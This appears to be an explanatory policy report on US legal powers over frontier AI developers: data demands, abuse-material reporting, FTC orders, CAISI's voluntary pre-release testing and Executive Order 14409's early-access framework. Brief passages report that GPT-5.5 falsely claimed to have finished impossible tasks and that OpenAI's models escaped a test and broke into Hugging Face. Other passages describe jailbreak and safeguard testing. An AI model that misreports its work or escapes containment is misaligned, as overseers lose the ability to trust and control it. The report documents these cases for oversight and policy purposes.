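- A court order gets other records about the account, such as a detailed log of when someone used a model. Investigators must give a judge specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation.
- A search warrant gets the contents of communications. A judge must find probable cause.

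The Act's text still lets officials get some stored content with a subpoena if they notify the user. But in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution requires a warrant for email, and large providers have insisted on one since. Anthropic counts prompts and responses as content in its report on government requests. OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives US investigators a user's content.

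A company may tell the user about a request unless a judge orders it not to. The judge can do so if notice would endanger someone or seriously harm the investigation, for example by prompting the suspect to destroy evidence. Without such an order, both Anthropic and OpenAI promise to notify the user, except in emergencies. The Act also lets a company hand over data voluntarily, without a warrant, if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

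It is unclear how well the Act protects conversations with a chatbot. A chatbot developer best fits the Act's category of "remote computing service", a 1980s term for a company that stores or processes data for the public. The Act protects content held by such a company only if the company holds it solely to provide storage or processing and has no permission to access it to provide any other service. Users' chats may therefore lose the Act's protection if the developer's terms let it train new models on them. Those users would have to rely on the Fourth Amendment, and courts disagree about how far it protects data people give to a company. The companies' warrant policies may protect users more than the Act does, but a company can change its policy.

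The CLOUD Act of 2018 made clear that these demands reach data stored abroad. Congress passed it while the Supreme Court was considering whether Microsoft had to produce emails from a server in Ireland. A US provider must now hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever the server is, so an AI company can't put prompts beyond a US warrant by keeping them in Frankfurt. The rules on judges and secrecy stay the same. The company can ask the court to cancel or change the warrant if the user is a foreigner living abroad and compliance would risk breaking the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States.

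OpenAI serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish company, and tells non-Irish police to request those users' data through government-to-government channels. US law may reach further than this policy. If the American company has practical control over the Irish company's data, a US court could order it to produce them.

The CLOUD Act also allows British and Australian authorities, under agreements with the US government, to send orders for data directly to US companies without a US judge's approval. The orders can't target Americans or people in the United States.

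### National security letters and section 702

A national security letter is a written demand from the FBI in a terrorism or counterintelligence investigation. A senior official signs it, and no judge approves it. The FBI can use it to get a customer's name, address and length of service from a communications provider, as well as billing records of calls and their electronic equivalents. The FBI can't use it to get prompts or outputs. If an official certifies that disclosure would cause certain harms, such as interference with an investigation, the FBI can forbid the company to tell anyone about the letter. The company can make the government justify the ban in court.

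Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) goes much further because it covers the content of communications. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence can authorise surveillance of foreigners outside the United States for up to a year at a time. A special court reviews the categories of intelligence and the procedures, but no judge approves the individual targets. The government then sends a directive to an "electronic communication service provider", which must help in secret. A directive to an AI company could cover a foreign user's prompts and the model's answers, including future ones. The company can challenge the directive only in the same special court.

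In April 2024 Congress widened the definition of a provider. The definition already covered telephone companies, email services and remote computing services, and so probably chatbot developers. It now also covers any other service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to carry or store communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels, homes and restaurants. This removes most of the doubt about whether AI developers are covered. The change may matter more for the companies that run their data centres, since the government could direct one of those companies to help without the developer knowing.

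Congress let Section 702 expire in June 2026, and a month later lawmakers were in no rush to act, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026). On 20 November, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner were pushing to renew it before the new Congress took office, Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Privacy advocates objected that this would defy the voters in the midterm elections.

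Despite the lapse, the law lets collection continue until the court's current annual approval expires, and companies must still comply (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). An approval in force in June 2026 cannot run beyond June 2027. Some lawmakers feared that companies would go to court and stop complying in the meantime, but people on all sides of the debate told McDaniel that such challenges would probably fail.

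### Abuse material and cyber incidents

Federal law requires online providers that know of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit organisation that passes the information to police. Providers must report even without an official's request or a judge's order. The duty covers realistic generated images as well as photographs that users upload. The report can include the image, the account details and the conversation around it, and the provider must keep what it reported for a year. The reporting law does not require providers to search for the material or forbid them to tell the user about a report.

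AI developers do search for abuse material. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 15,079 reports for January to June 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for previously unknown images. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports for the same six months.

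The general federal duty to report cyberattacks has not yet taken effect. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require certain organisations to tell CISA about a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline to finish the necessary rule. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final version went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

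CISA's 2024 proposal would probably have covered the largest AI developers, because it applied to most organisations above a certain size in sectors such as information technology. Many commenters asked for a narrower scope, so the final rule may differ. CISA will be able to subpoena an organisation it believes has failed to report, without a judge's prior approval. The Act doesn't stop a company from telling others about an attack. Reports would contain technical details of the intrusion and would rarely include users' prompts.

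CIRCIA also fits poorly when a model is the attacker, because it requires the victim to report. A developer would have to report the theft of its model weights. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a CIRCIA rule would have required Hugging Face to report the break-in, if it covered the company. The act is separate from the vulnerability clearinghouse in Executive Order 14409.

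The White House has tried to fill part of this gap. In October 2026, President Trump's Super Intelligence Force announced an industry-wide mandate to notify the government of incidents immediately and fix them, Curi reported. The task force, which FTC chair Andrew Ferguson co-chairs, was responding to what it called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems. Curi's report cites no statute behind the mandate. Without one, a developer would break no law by ignoring the announcement, but Ferguson is already investigating the industry.

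### Government requests in the developers' own figures

OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of the requests they receive for users' data. OpenAI reported 71 requests for the second half of 2024. Its latest figures total 794 for the first half of 2026, about eleven times as many. Anthropic receives far fewer requests. Its latest report covers the second half of 2025.

| Requests received | OpenAI, July–Dec 2024 | OpenAI, July–Dec 2025 | OpenAI, Jan–June 2026 | Anthropic, July–Dec 2025 |
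|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account details and other non-content data | 57 | 224 | 620 | 20 |
| Content | 13 | 75 | 146 | 2 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 | 0 |

Companies don't disclose data in response to every request. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed at least some data in response to 62 of 75 content requests and 146 of 224 non-content requests, but only 1 of 10 emergency requests. Anthropic provided data for both content requests it received, which concerned eight accounts, and for 7 of 20 non-content requests.

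The law allows companies to publish the number of national security demands they receive only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported 0–249 for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic reported 0–99 for 2024. Both ranges include zero, so an outsider can't tell whether either company has ever received a national security letter or a section 702 directive.

These numbers are small for services with so many users. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent NCMEC about 160 reports for every government request it received. Most of its disclosures of user information to the authorities therefore start with its own detection systems. The request figures exclude demands for a company's own records, such as those from the FTC.

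### What could reach a 30-day store of conversations

Suppose Calder, the invented developer from the earlier examples, keeps every prompt and answer for 30 days to detect misuse, then deletes them. On 1 March a user in Ohio asks its model for help writing ransomware. Calder would normally delete the conversation on 31 March.

On 20 March the FBI sends Calder a preservation request, which doesn't need a judge's approval. Calder must preserve the data it already holds on that account, which goes back to 18 February, for 90 days, and the FBI can renew the request for another 90. Calder doesn't hand over anything until May, when a judge issues a warrant and the FBI gets the conversation of 1 March. If the FBI had first written on 5 April, Calder would no longer have had the conversation.

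The preservation request doesn't cover conversations held after 20 March. The FBI would need a further request or warrant for those, or a wiretap order to follow them live.

| Power | Judge first? | What it can take from Calder's store |
|---|---|---|
| FTC civil investigative demand | No | Calder's reports and statistics on misuse; probably not customers' conversations |
| Subpoena for account data | No | The user's basic details |
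| Stored Communications Act warrant | Yes | The prompts and answers of the accounts it names, including those on servers abroad |
| National security letter | No | Name, address, length of service and billing records |
| Section 702 directive | Only for the overall programme | Prompts and answers of a foreign target abroad, but not of the user in Ohio |
| Abuse-material reporting | No | Whatever Calder reports to NCMEC, which it must then keep for a year |
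| CIRCIA, once in force | No | Technical facts about a break-in, if hackers got into the store |

None of these laws would have required Calder to keep the conversations. If it had deleted them immediately, the warrant would have produced only account details. But a company can't always rely on routine deletion, because it must stop destroying relevant evidence once it expects an investigation or lawsuit. In May 2025 a federal judge hearing the *New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and the order lasted until that September.

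### Consent orders and model deletion

None of these demands makes a release unlawful, so Calder could release a new model on the same day it received a demand. Officials who find something alarming in the records need another legal power to act on it.

The FTC can obtain an order that restricts a product or requires a company to delete a model, but the process is slow. An investigation can end in a consent order, a settlement in which the company accepts binding restrictions, often for 20 years. If the company won't settle, the FTC has to bring a case and win it.

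The clearest precedent is the FTC's case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about its use of facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. A frontier developer could face a deletion order on the same theory only if it had trained its model on data it should not have used.

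The FTC's case against Rite Aid was closer to a case about safety. The FTC alleged that the pharmacy chain had used facial recognition without reasonable safeguards, leading staff to wrongly accuse customers of shoplifting. In 2023 the company agreed not to use the technology for surveillance for five years and to delete the images and the algorithms it had built from them. If the FTC could show that a developer's weak safeguards had caused similar harm to consumers, it might seek comparable limits on a chatbot, though it has not yet done so with a frontier model.

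These orders also depend on who runs the agency. In 2024 the FTC barred Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant, from offering a service for generating customer reviews. A year later, under new leadership, the FTC set aside the order and said the order unduly burdened AI innovation. In all of these cases, the FTC acted on products already in use, long after their launch.

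## Voluntary testing by the Commerce Department's AI centre

CAISI often tests models before launch because five leading developers have agreed to let it. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It can't stop a launch. In June 2026, administration officials told it to pause its public reports.

### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

In August 2024 the centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to major new models before and after release. In return it would suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding.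 OpenAI could therefore have launched a model without showing it to the institute and not breached any enforceable contract.

The agreements continued after the change of president. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI, dropping "safety" from the name. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that national security had become a cover for censorship and regulation, but the Commerce Department kept the testing and made CAISI industry's main point of contact in government for testing.

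On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST did not say which terms had changed. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and staff from other agencies can take part. Those agencies also give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

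Later that month the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements and gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

### How a test works

The developer first decides which version of the model to supply. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave CAISI access to two checkpoints, which are saved states of a model in training. One closely matched the version OpenAI planned to launch, and the other refused fewer requests. NIST says developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.

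Testers need the second version because the launch version may refuse to write an exploit, and so fail the test, even if it could have written a good one. Officials also want to know what the model could do for someone who later gets past the refusals with a jailbreak.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared the Chinese model with Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. To measure capability, CAISI used versions of the American models with the filters around them turned off but their training to refuse still in place. The American models' scores may therefore understate what they can do.

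Tests that are rushed or use too little computing power tend to make a model look less dangerous than it is. Neither of NIST's announcements sets a minimum testing period, and OpenAI did not publish the length of CAISI's test of GPT-5.5. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested the same model's knowledge of biology, had it from 2 to 9 April. A week is enough to run automated tests, but it gives experts little time to learn how to get the best work out of a new model. The UK's AI Security Institute let GPT-5.5 use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt at a simulated network attack and found that performance was still improving at that limit.

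CAISI then measures capabilities in two main ways. The first is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring. ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. Its score is the share of 16 milestones it reaches across all the tasks. The milestones run from reproducing a crash to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

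The second way is expert probing, where specialists work with the model on realistic problems. For GPT-5.5, CAISI and other agencies studied whether the model could help biology experts in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. The cyber specialists mainly used the launch version and switched to the less restricted one when it refused. Probing can reveal abilities that no benchmark covers, but the results depend on the specialists' judgement and are harder for others to check.

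Tests of safeguards must keep the filters on, because they measure what an ordinary user could extract. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI sent each model 30 plainly malicious requests about hacking. It then repeated them using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. It also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained, since a model can comply with a request and still give a useless answer.

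After testing, CAISI gives the developer its findings. The developer can fix the model, ignore the findings, or summarise them in its system card. In 2025, for example, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined them could take over that computer in about half of attempts. OpenAI said it fixed both flaws within one business day.

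### Published results

The earliest public results come from joint tests with the UK in late 2024. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024). Anthropic released the model on 22 October. The institutes' *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* came out four weeks later, so outsiders could not use it to argue against the launch beforehand.

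The American team gave the model 40 public hacking puzzles, and it solved 13, one fewer than the best comparison model. They also tried publicly available jailbreaks, and most worked. Anthropic had already released the model when *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, called the biology and safeguard results alarming.

In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published the results of a test of OpenAI's o1 that covered biology, cyber capabilities, and software and AI development. The model solved 18 of the 40 cybersecurity puzzles. Both technical reports described the methods in enough detail for other researchers to criticise or repeat much of the work.

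Much less is public about CAISI's test of GPT-5.5, because the account consists of a few sentences in OpenAI's system card, with no scores. In biology, CAISI found no sign of a broad increase in dangerous capabilities over a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained not to refuse. In cybersecurity, GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on hacking puzzles and on a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, but the specialists saw only a marginal gain over GPT-5.3-Codex.

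The same card reports that GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of the UK institute's expert-level cyber tasks at least once in five attempts, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4, although the margins of error overlap. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

CAISI's own scores for GPT-5.5 appeared a few months later in the GLM-5.2 assessment, where the American models served as a comparison:

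| Benchmark, score in % | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 57.2 | 40.7 | 38.1 | 21.4 |
| CTF Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 65.6 | 70.5 | 48.4 | 39.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public software tasks) | 89.6 | 81.0 | 87.1 | 75.3 |
| PortBench (CAISI's private software tasks) | 80.1 | 78.0 | 60.7 | 41.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 92.9 | 95.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |

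Mythos Preview was well ahead at building exploits, while GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on the puzzles, by a margin small enough to be chance. So even within cyber, which model appears most dangerous depends on the benchmark. The science questions no longer distinguish between the models.

The two software rows show why a government might want to write its own tests. GLM-5.2 was about 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public benchmark and 36 points behind on PortBench, CAISI's private one. The gap may be larger on PortBench partly because that test is harder. But developers can also train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and keeping the questions private prevents this.

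CAISI also combines the benchmarks into one capability score, on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model scoring 400 points higher would have odds of 10 to 1, or about a 91% chance of solving it. On the cyber version of this scale, GLM-5.2 was level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

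Later in July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared another Chinese model with the leading American ones. On ExploitBench, the most capable American models achieved arbitrary code execution on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. The best two models completed the simulated network attack in six and seven of ten attempts, up from a record of three when the UK institute tested GPT-5.5. The simulation has no active defenders and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, so its results apply to small, badly protected networks and not to a well-defended company.

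### What the agreements leave out

CAISI can't block a release. If it finds something dangerous, it can warn the developer and tell other officials, who may have powers of their own. It appears to have tested Fable 5 in the days before the Commerce Department forced the model offline, but Transformer wrote that CAISI's evaluations seemed to have little influence on the decision.

Nobody has a duty to publish the test results, as the Congressional Research Service noted about the 2024 agreements. As a result, the developer usually writes the public account of how its model was tested. According to Transformer, the system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none from CAISI. Outsiders can't tell whether CAISI found fewer problems or its findings stayed confidential.

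A developer that doesn't sign an agreement is not part of the voluntary testing system. NIST named neither Meta nor Amazon, which also build large models, in its two announcements. CAISI doesn't need permission to test a model whose weights are public. For example, it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers.

The tests can also miss whole categories of risk. OpenAI said CAISI tested GPT-5.5 only for biology and cyber risks. Apollo Research, a private organisation, tested the model for deception and found that it falsely claimed to have finished an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4. The gap in CAISI's testing matters because the worst public incident of summer 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face, began when OpenAI's models escaped from a test. Officials can use tests of hacking skill to judge how much damage an escaped model could do, but those tests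 don't measure how likely a model is to escape.

CAISI's weakness is probably due more to its small budget and low standing than to its lack of legal power. The British institute has no direct regulatory powers either, but according to Transformer it has more influence within its own government than CAISI has in Washington. There is also a reasonable case for keeping testers free of enforcement powers, because developers may be more willing to hand over a model with its safeguards removed to people who can't punish them for what they find.

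### The halt to public reports

On 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays that one of the officials was Sean Cairncross, who heads ONCD, and that the concern was misuse of advanced models in cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI could still test models and share results within the government.

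The order had already moved some of the centre's work elsewhere, giving the classified cyber benchmark to a group of agencies that includes the NSA. People familiar with the matter told the *Journal* that some officials believed the order was assigning a new group work that CAISI already did. The government also left CAISI off the list of agencies in its new "Gold Eagle" clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, according to The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*. The White House told the *Journal* in response that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda.

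Withholding test methods and exploits is justified, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into a browser would help attackers and a published benchmark soon becomes useless. These reasons do not justify withholding a summary score, and CAISI continued to publish such scores for American models when it compared them with Chinese ones.

Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked Cairncross and the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let the centre publish where possible, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He argued that open findings help American researchers and that CAISI's work on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid insecure models.

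The reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 still appeared after the pause began, but they seem to have been narrower than earlier ones. Representative Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick in August about reports that CAISI no longer published findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models. The administration had told CAISI in its AI Action Plan to study this and publish the results as appropriate. Khanna asked for the justification by 1 September.

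### Budget, leadership and independence

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million by including half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It reported that the UK institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. A House bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and write its role into law, which would make the centre harder for an administration to close or ignore.

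The centre has well-regarded staff but has struggled to keep a director. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. In April 2026 the administration put Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in charge of the centre and removed him four days later. Transformer attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*, 2026), while Khanna cited reports that the White House had forced him out. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. The department expected to name a permanent head within weeks, but the post was still vacant in early November.

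The White House has meanwhile become more involved with the centre. In October the administration was planning to have three senior CAISI officials report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre six months earlier. The Associated Press's November story about informal reporting to a White House office was based on accounts from two former government officials.

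Critics fear that political appointees could alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others told the AP that closeness to the President could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. An unnamed White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes its AI decisions. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre, pointing instead to the President's Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that he had commissioned.

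Better coordination is a benefit, given how little CAISI's tests seem to have counted in June. But Cairncross's office also asks developers to limit releases, so the same people could both request a delay and supervise the tests that would justify it. Pressure could produce a lenient result for a company in favour or a harsh one for a company out of favour, and the removal of Burns makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. Nobody has publicly shown that officials changed a test result. With CAISI's reports on hold, the best outside check is the British institute, which tests many of the same models and whose findings still appear in developers' system cards.

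## The 30-day early-access framework of Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409 puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of examining new models with strong hacking abilities. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only advises them. The order invites developers to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before any outside partner gets it. The order is published in the Federal Register, but the White House has refused to release the framework that agencies wrote to carry it out.

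### From Claude Mythos Preview to the signing

The order was a response to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic withheld the model from general release in April 2026 because attackers could have used it to find and exploit unknown software flaws, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). Other developers soon had models with similar abilities.

In June, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. A US official corrected this account, saying that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was an exercise to test the security of internal networks (Defense One, 2026). Even the corrected account helps explain why officials wanted to see such models early. In May, Representative Jim Himes, Warner's counterpart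 in the House, had said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access (Defense One, *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access*, 2026). He also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role.

In early May the White House was still considering how much power the government should have over the release of new AI models. One option was a formal government review before release. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that some officials preferred a system that gave the government first access to models but no power to block their release. Others publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines before companies can sell them.

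The draft that reached President Trump followed the milder option. He invited AI executives to the Oval Office to watch him sign it on 21 May, but cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand. R&D World reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks, formerly the administration's AI adviser, had called him to argue that the draft's 90-day review window would slow American labs in the race with China. Trump said he did not want a regulatory "blocker".

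Trump signed a nearly identical text 12 days later. Lennett (2026) compared the two versions in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* and found that the window for government access had shrunk from "up to 90 days" to 30. Both versions called the framework voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing. A company that feels free to decline a voluntary window can't be slowed by it, so the lobbying suggests that some in the industry expected developers to be pressured to take part.

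### What section 3 provides

Section 3 gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to develop a way to test models and a framework for getting access to them.

Under section 3(a), the agencies must develop a classified process for benchmarking models' hacking ability and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. Read literally, the provision gives the director power over the threshold but does not say who applies it to a particular model. Defense One reports that the director also applies it.

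Which models a threshold covers depends on the choice of tests as much as on the pass mark. Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 at building exploits in CAISI's tests but not at hacking puzzles, so a threshold based on only one of these skills could cover one model and miss the other. Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

Under the voluntary framework described in Section 3(b), developers "would be able to" first ask the government whether a model "under development" is covered. They can therefore ask before training ends, although further training may push the model over the threshold. The order sets no deadline for the answer and no penalty for not asking.

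If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is the first trusted partner. Many reports, including *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026), shortened this clause to 30 days before release. But the public release comes after the trusted partners have had the model, and the order does not limit how long they may have it to themselves. A developer could also give the government less than 30 days, such as a week. The order doesn't cover a developer that skips the partners and releases directly to the public.

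The government's access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order leaves the details to the framework. The rules on use could matter a great deal to a developer because they could determine whether an agency may only test the model or may also use it in its operations.

The developer can also "collaborate" with the government to select the trusted partners, with the stated aims of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure. Section 2(c) lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might get access to covered models, which gives some idea of who the partners could be. The order sets no criteria for choosing partners and has no rule for cases where officials reject one the developer wants.

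Section 3(c) also states that nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) omits the words "in this section", which makes the promise look broader than it is. Even the narrower promise largely restates existing law. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing scheme without a statute, and that the order cites none.

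A developer also can't enforce the order in court, because section 5(c) denies everyone any enforceable right under it. If officials leaked a model's details or kept testing after day 30, the developer would have to rely on its agreement with the government or on other laws, such as the statute that makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets.

### A dated example

Suppose Calder, the invented developer, finishes another model in February 2027 and uses every part of the framework.

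| Date | Step | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February | Calder finishes the model and asks whether it is covered | Calder |
| 26 February | The government answers that it is | The government |
| 1 March | Calder gives the agencies access | Calder |
| 1–30 March | The agencies test the model | The agencies, on terms Calder has accepted |
| By 30 March | Calder and officials settle the list of trusted partners | Both |
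| 31 March | The partners get the model | Calder |
| 28 April | Calder releases the model to the public | Calder |

The government gets the model 30 days before anyone else, and the public gets it 58 days after the government's access begins and 72 days after training ends. If "30 days before release" referred to public release, the public launch would have been on 31 March.

Calder could shorten the schedule without breaking any rule. It could ask the government during training whether its model is covered, offer ten days of access instead of 30, or give the partners a few days' head start instead of four weeks. It has less control over how long officials take to answer or to agree on partners. It could go ahead without waiting for officials, but it would then not know whether its model was covered or whether they objected to its partners.

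Under the May draft, a full 90 days of access would have moved the partners' start to 30 May and the public launch to 27 June. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra came out about two months apart. At that pace, a rival could release a better model during a 90-day review, which helps explain the industry's objection. A 30-day delay is less serious but still long enough to plan for. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), advised developers to consider whether their release timelines should allow for the 30 days.

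### The vulnerability clearinghouse

The government gains little from knowing that a model can break into a hospital's network unless someone then repairs the network. Section 2(d) of the order assigns part of that job to a clearinghouse, which the Treasury must form in consultation with ONCD, the NSA and CISA, and with voluntary help from AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws, confirms that they are real, decides which to fix first, and coordinates the distribution of patches.

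Suppose a bank, a power company and a software firm each use a frontier model to scan the same free software library without coordinating. Each finds the same ten flaws, so the few volunteers who maintain the library receive 30 reports, some of them possibly wrong, and don't know which flaws to fix first. A clearinghouse could have one organisation scan the library, check and rank the results, and send the repair to everyone who runs it.

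The trusted-partner stage is meant to give defenders a powerful model a few weeks before attackers get it, so that they can find and fix flaws in their own systems. The benefit depends on how quickly they can install patches. A large bank may do this in days, while a rural hospital with old equipment may take months.

The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse on 14 July, 12 days after the order's deadline, and named it GOLD EAGLE. It said the programme had already begun to take in and prioritise vulnerabilities, using existing legal authorities and resources. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) lists the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department as the implementing bodies. The White House did not name the companies taking part. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for a clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

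A more immediate weakness is that companies' legal protection for sharing information is temporary. Companies hesitate to tell each other about flaws in their systems if a customer could sue them over what they disclose, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from some of that liability. The protections lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress then extended them twice, the second time until 30 September 2026. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over the government's secrecy, a senior official said at the launch that without the protections "this effort is fundamentally challenged". In August the Senate voted to extend them until 11 December, while the House passed a spending bill without an extension.

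### The framework of August 2026

On 3 August a White House official said the agencies had finished the section 3 framework on time, but would not describe its contents or say when companies would start using it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. The official said the framework's unclassified status did not mean the government would "broadcast" it "to everyone".

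Administration staff went through the document with companies the next day. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia sent representatives, and Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) adds Microsoft. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* describes these companies as taking part in the process. That may be true, but the White House announced no agreements after the meeting, and attending a briefing does not commit a company to handing over a model.

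Companies without an invitation did not learn what the framework contained. It was also unclear whether foreign governments could be trusted partners. The European Union declined to comment and the United Kingdom did not respond, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. The second question matters to the British AI Security Institute, which also tests American models before release.

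Defense One reported that the White House told major developers in August that the programme would not include open-weight models. This exclusion is odd because a developer can't recall published weights, so a warning before release is more useful for an open-weight model than for one behind an API. Officials can download and test an open model after release, but attackers can get it at the same time, so defenders have no chance to prepare first.

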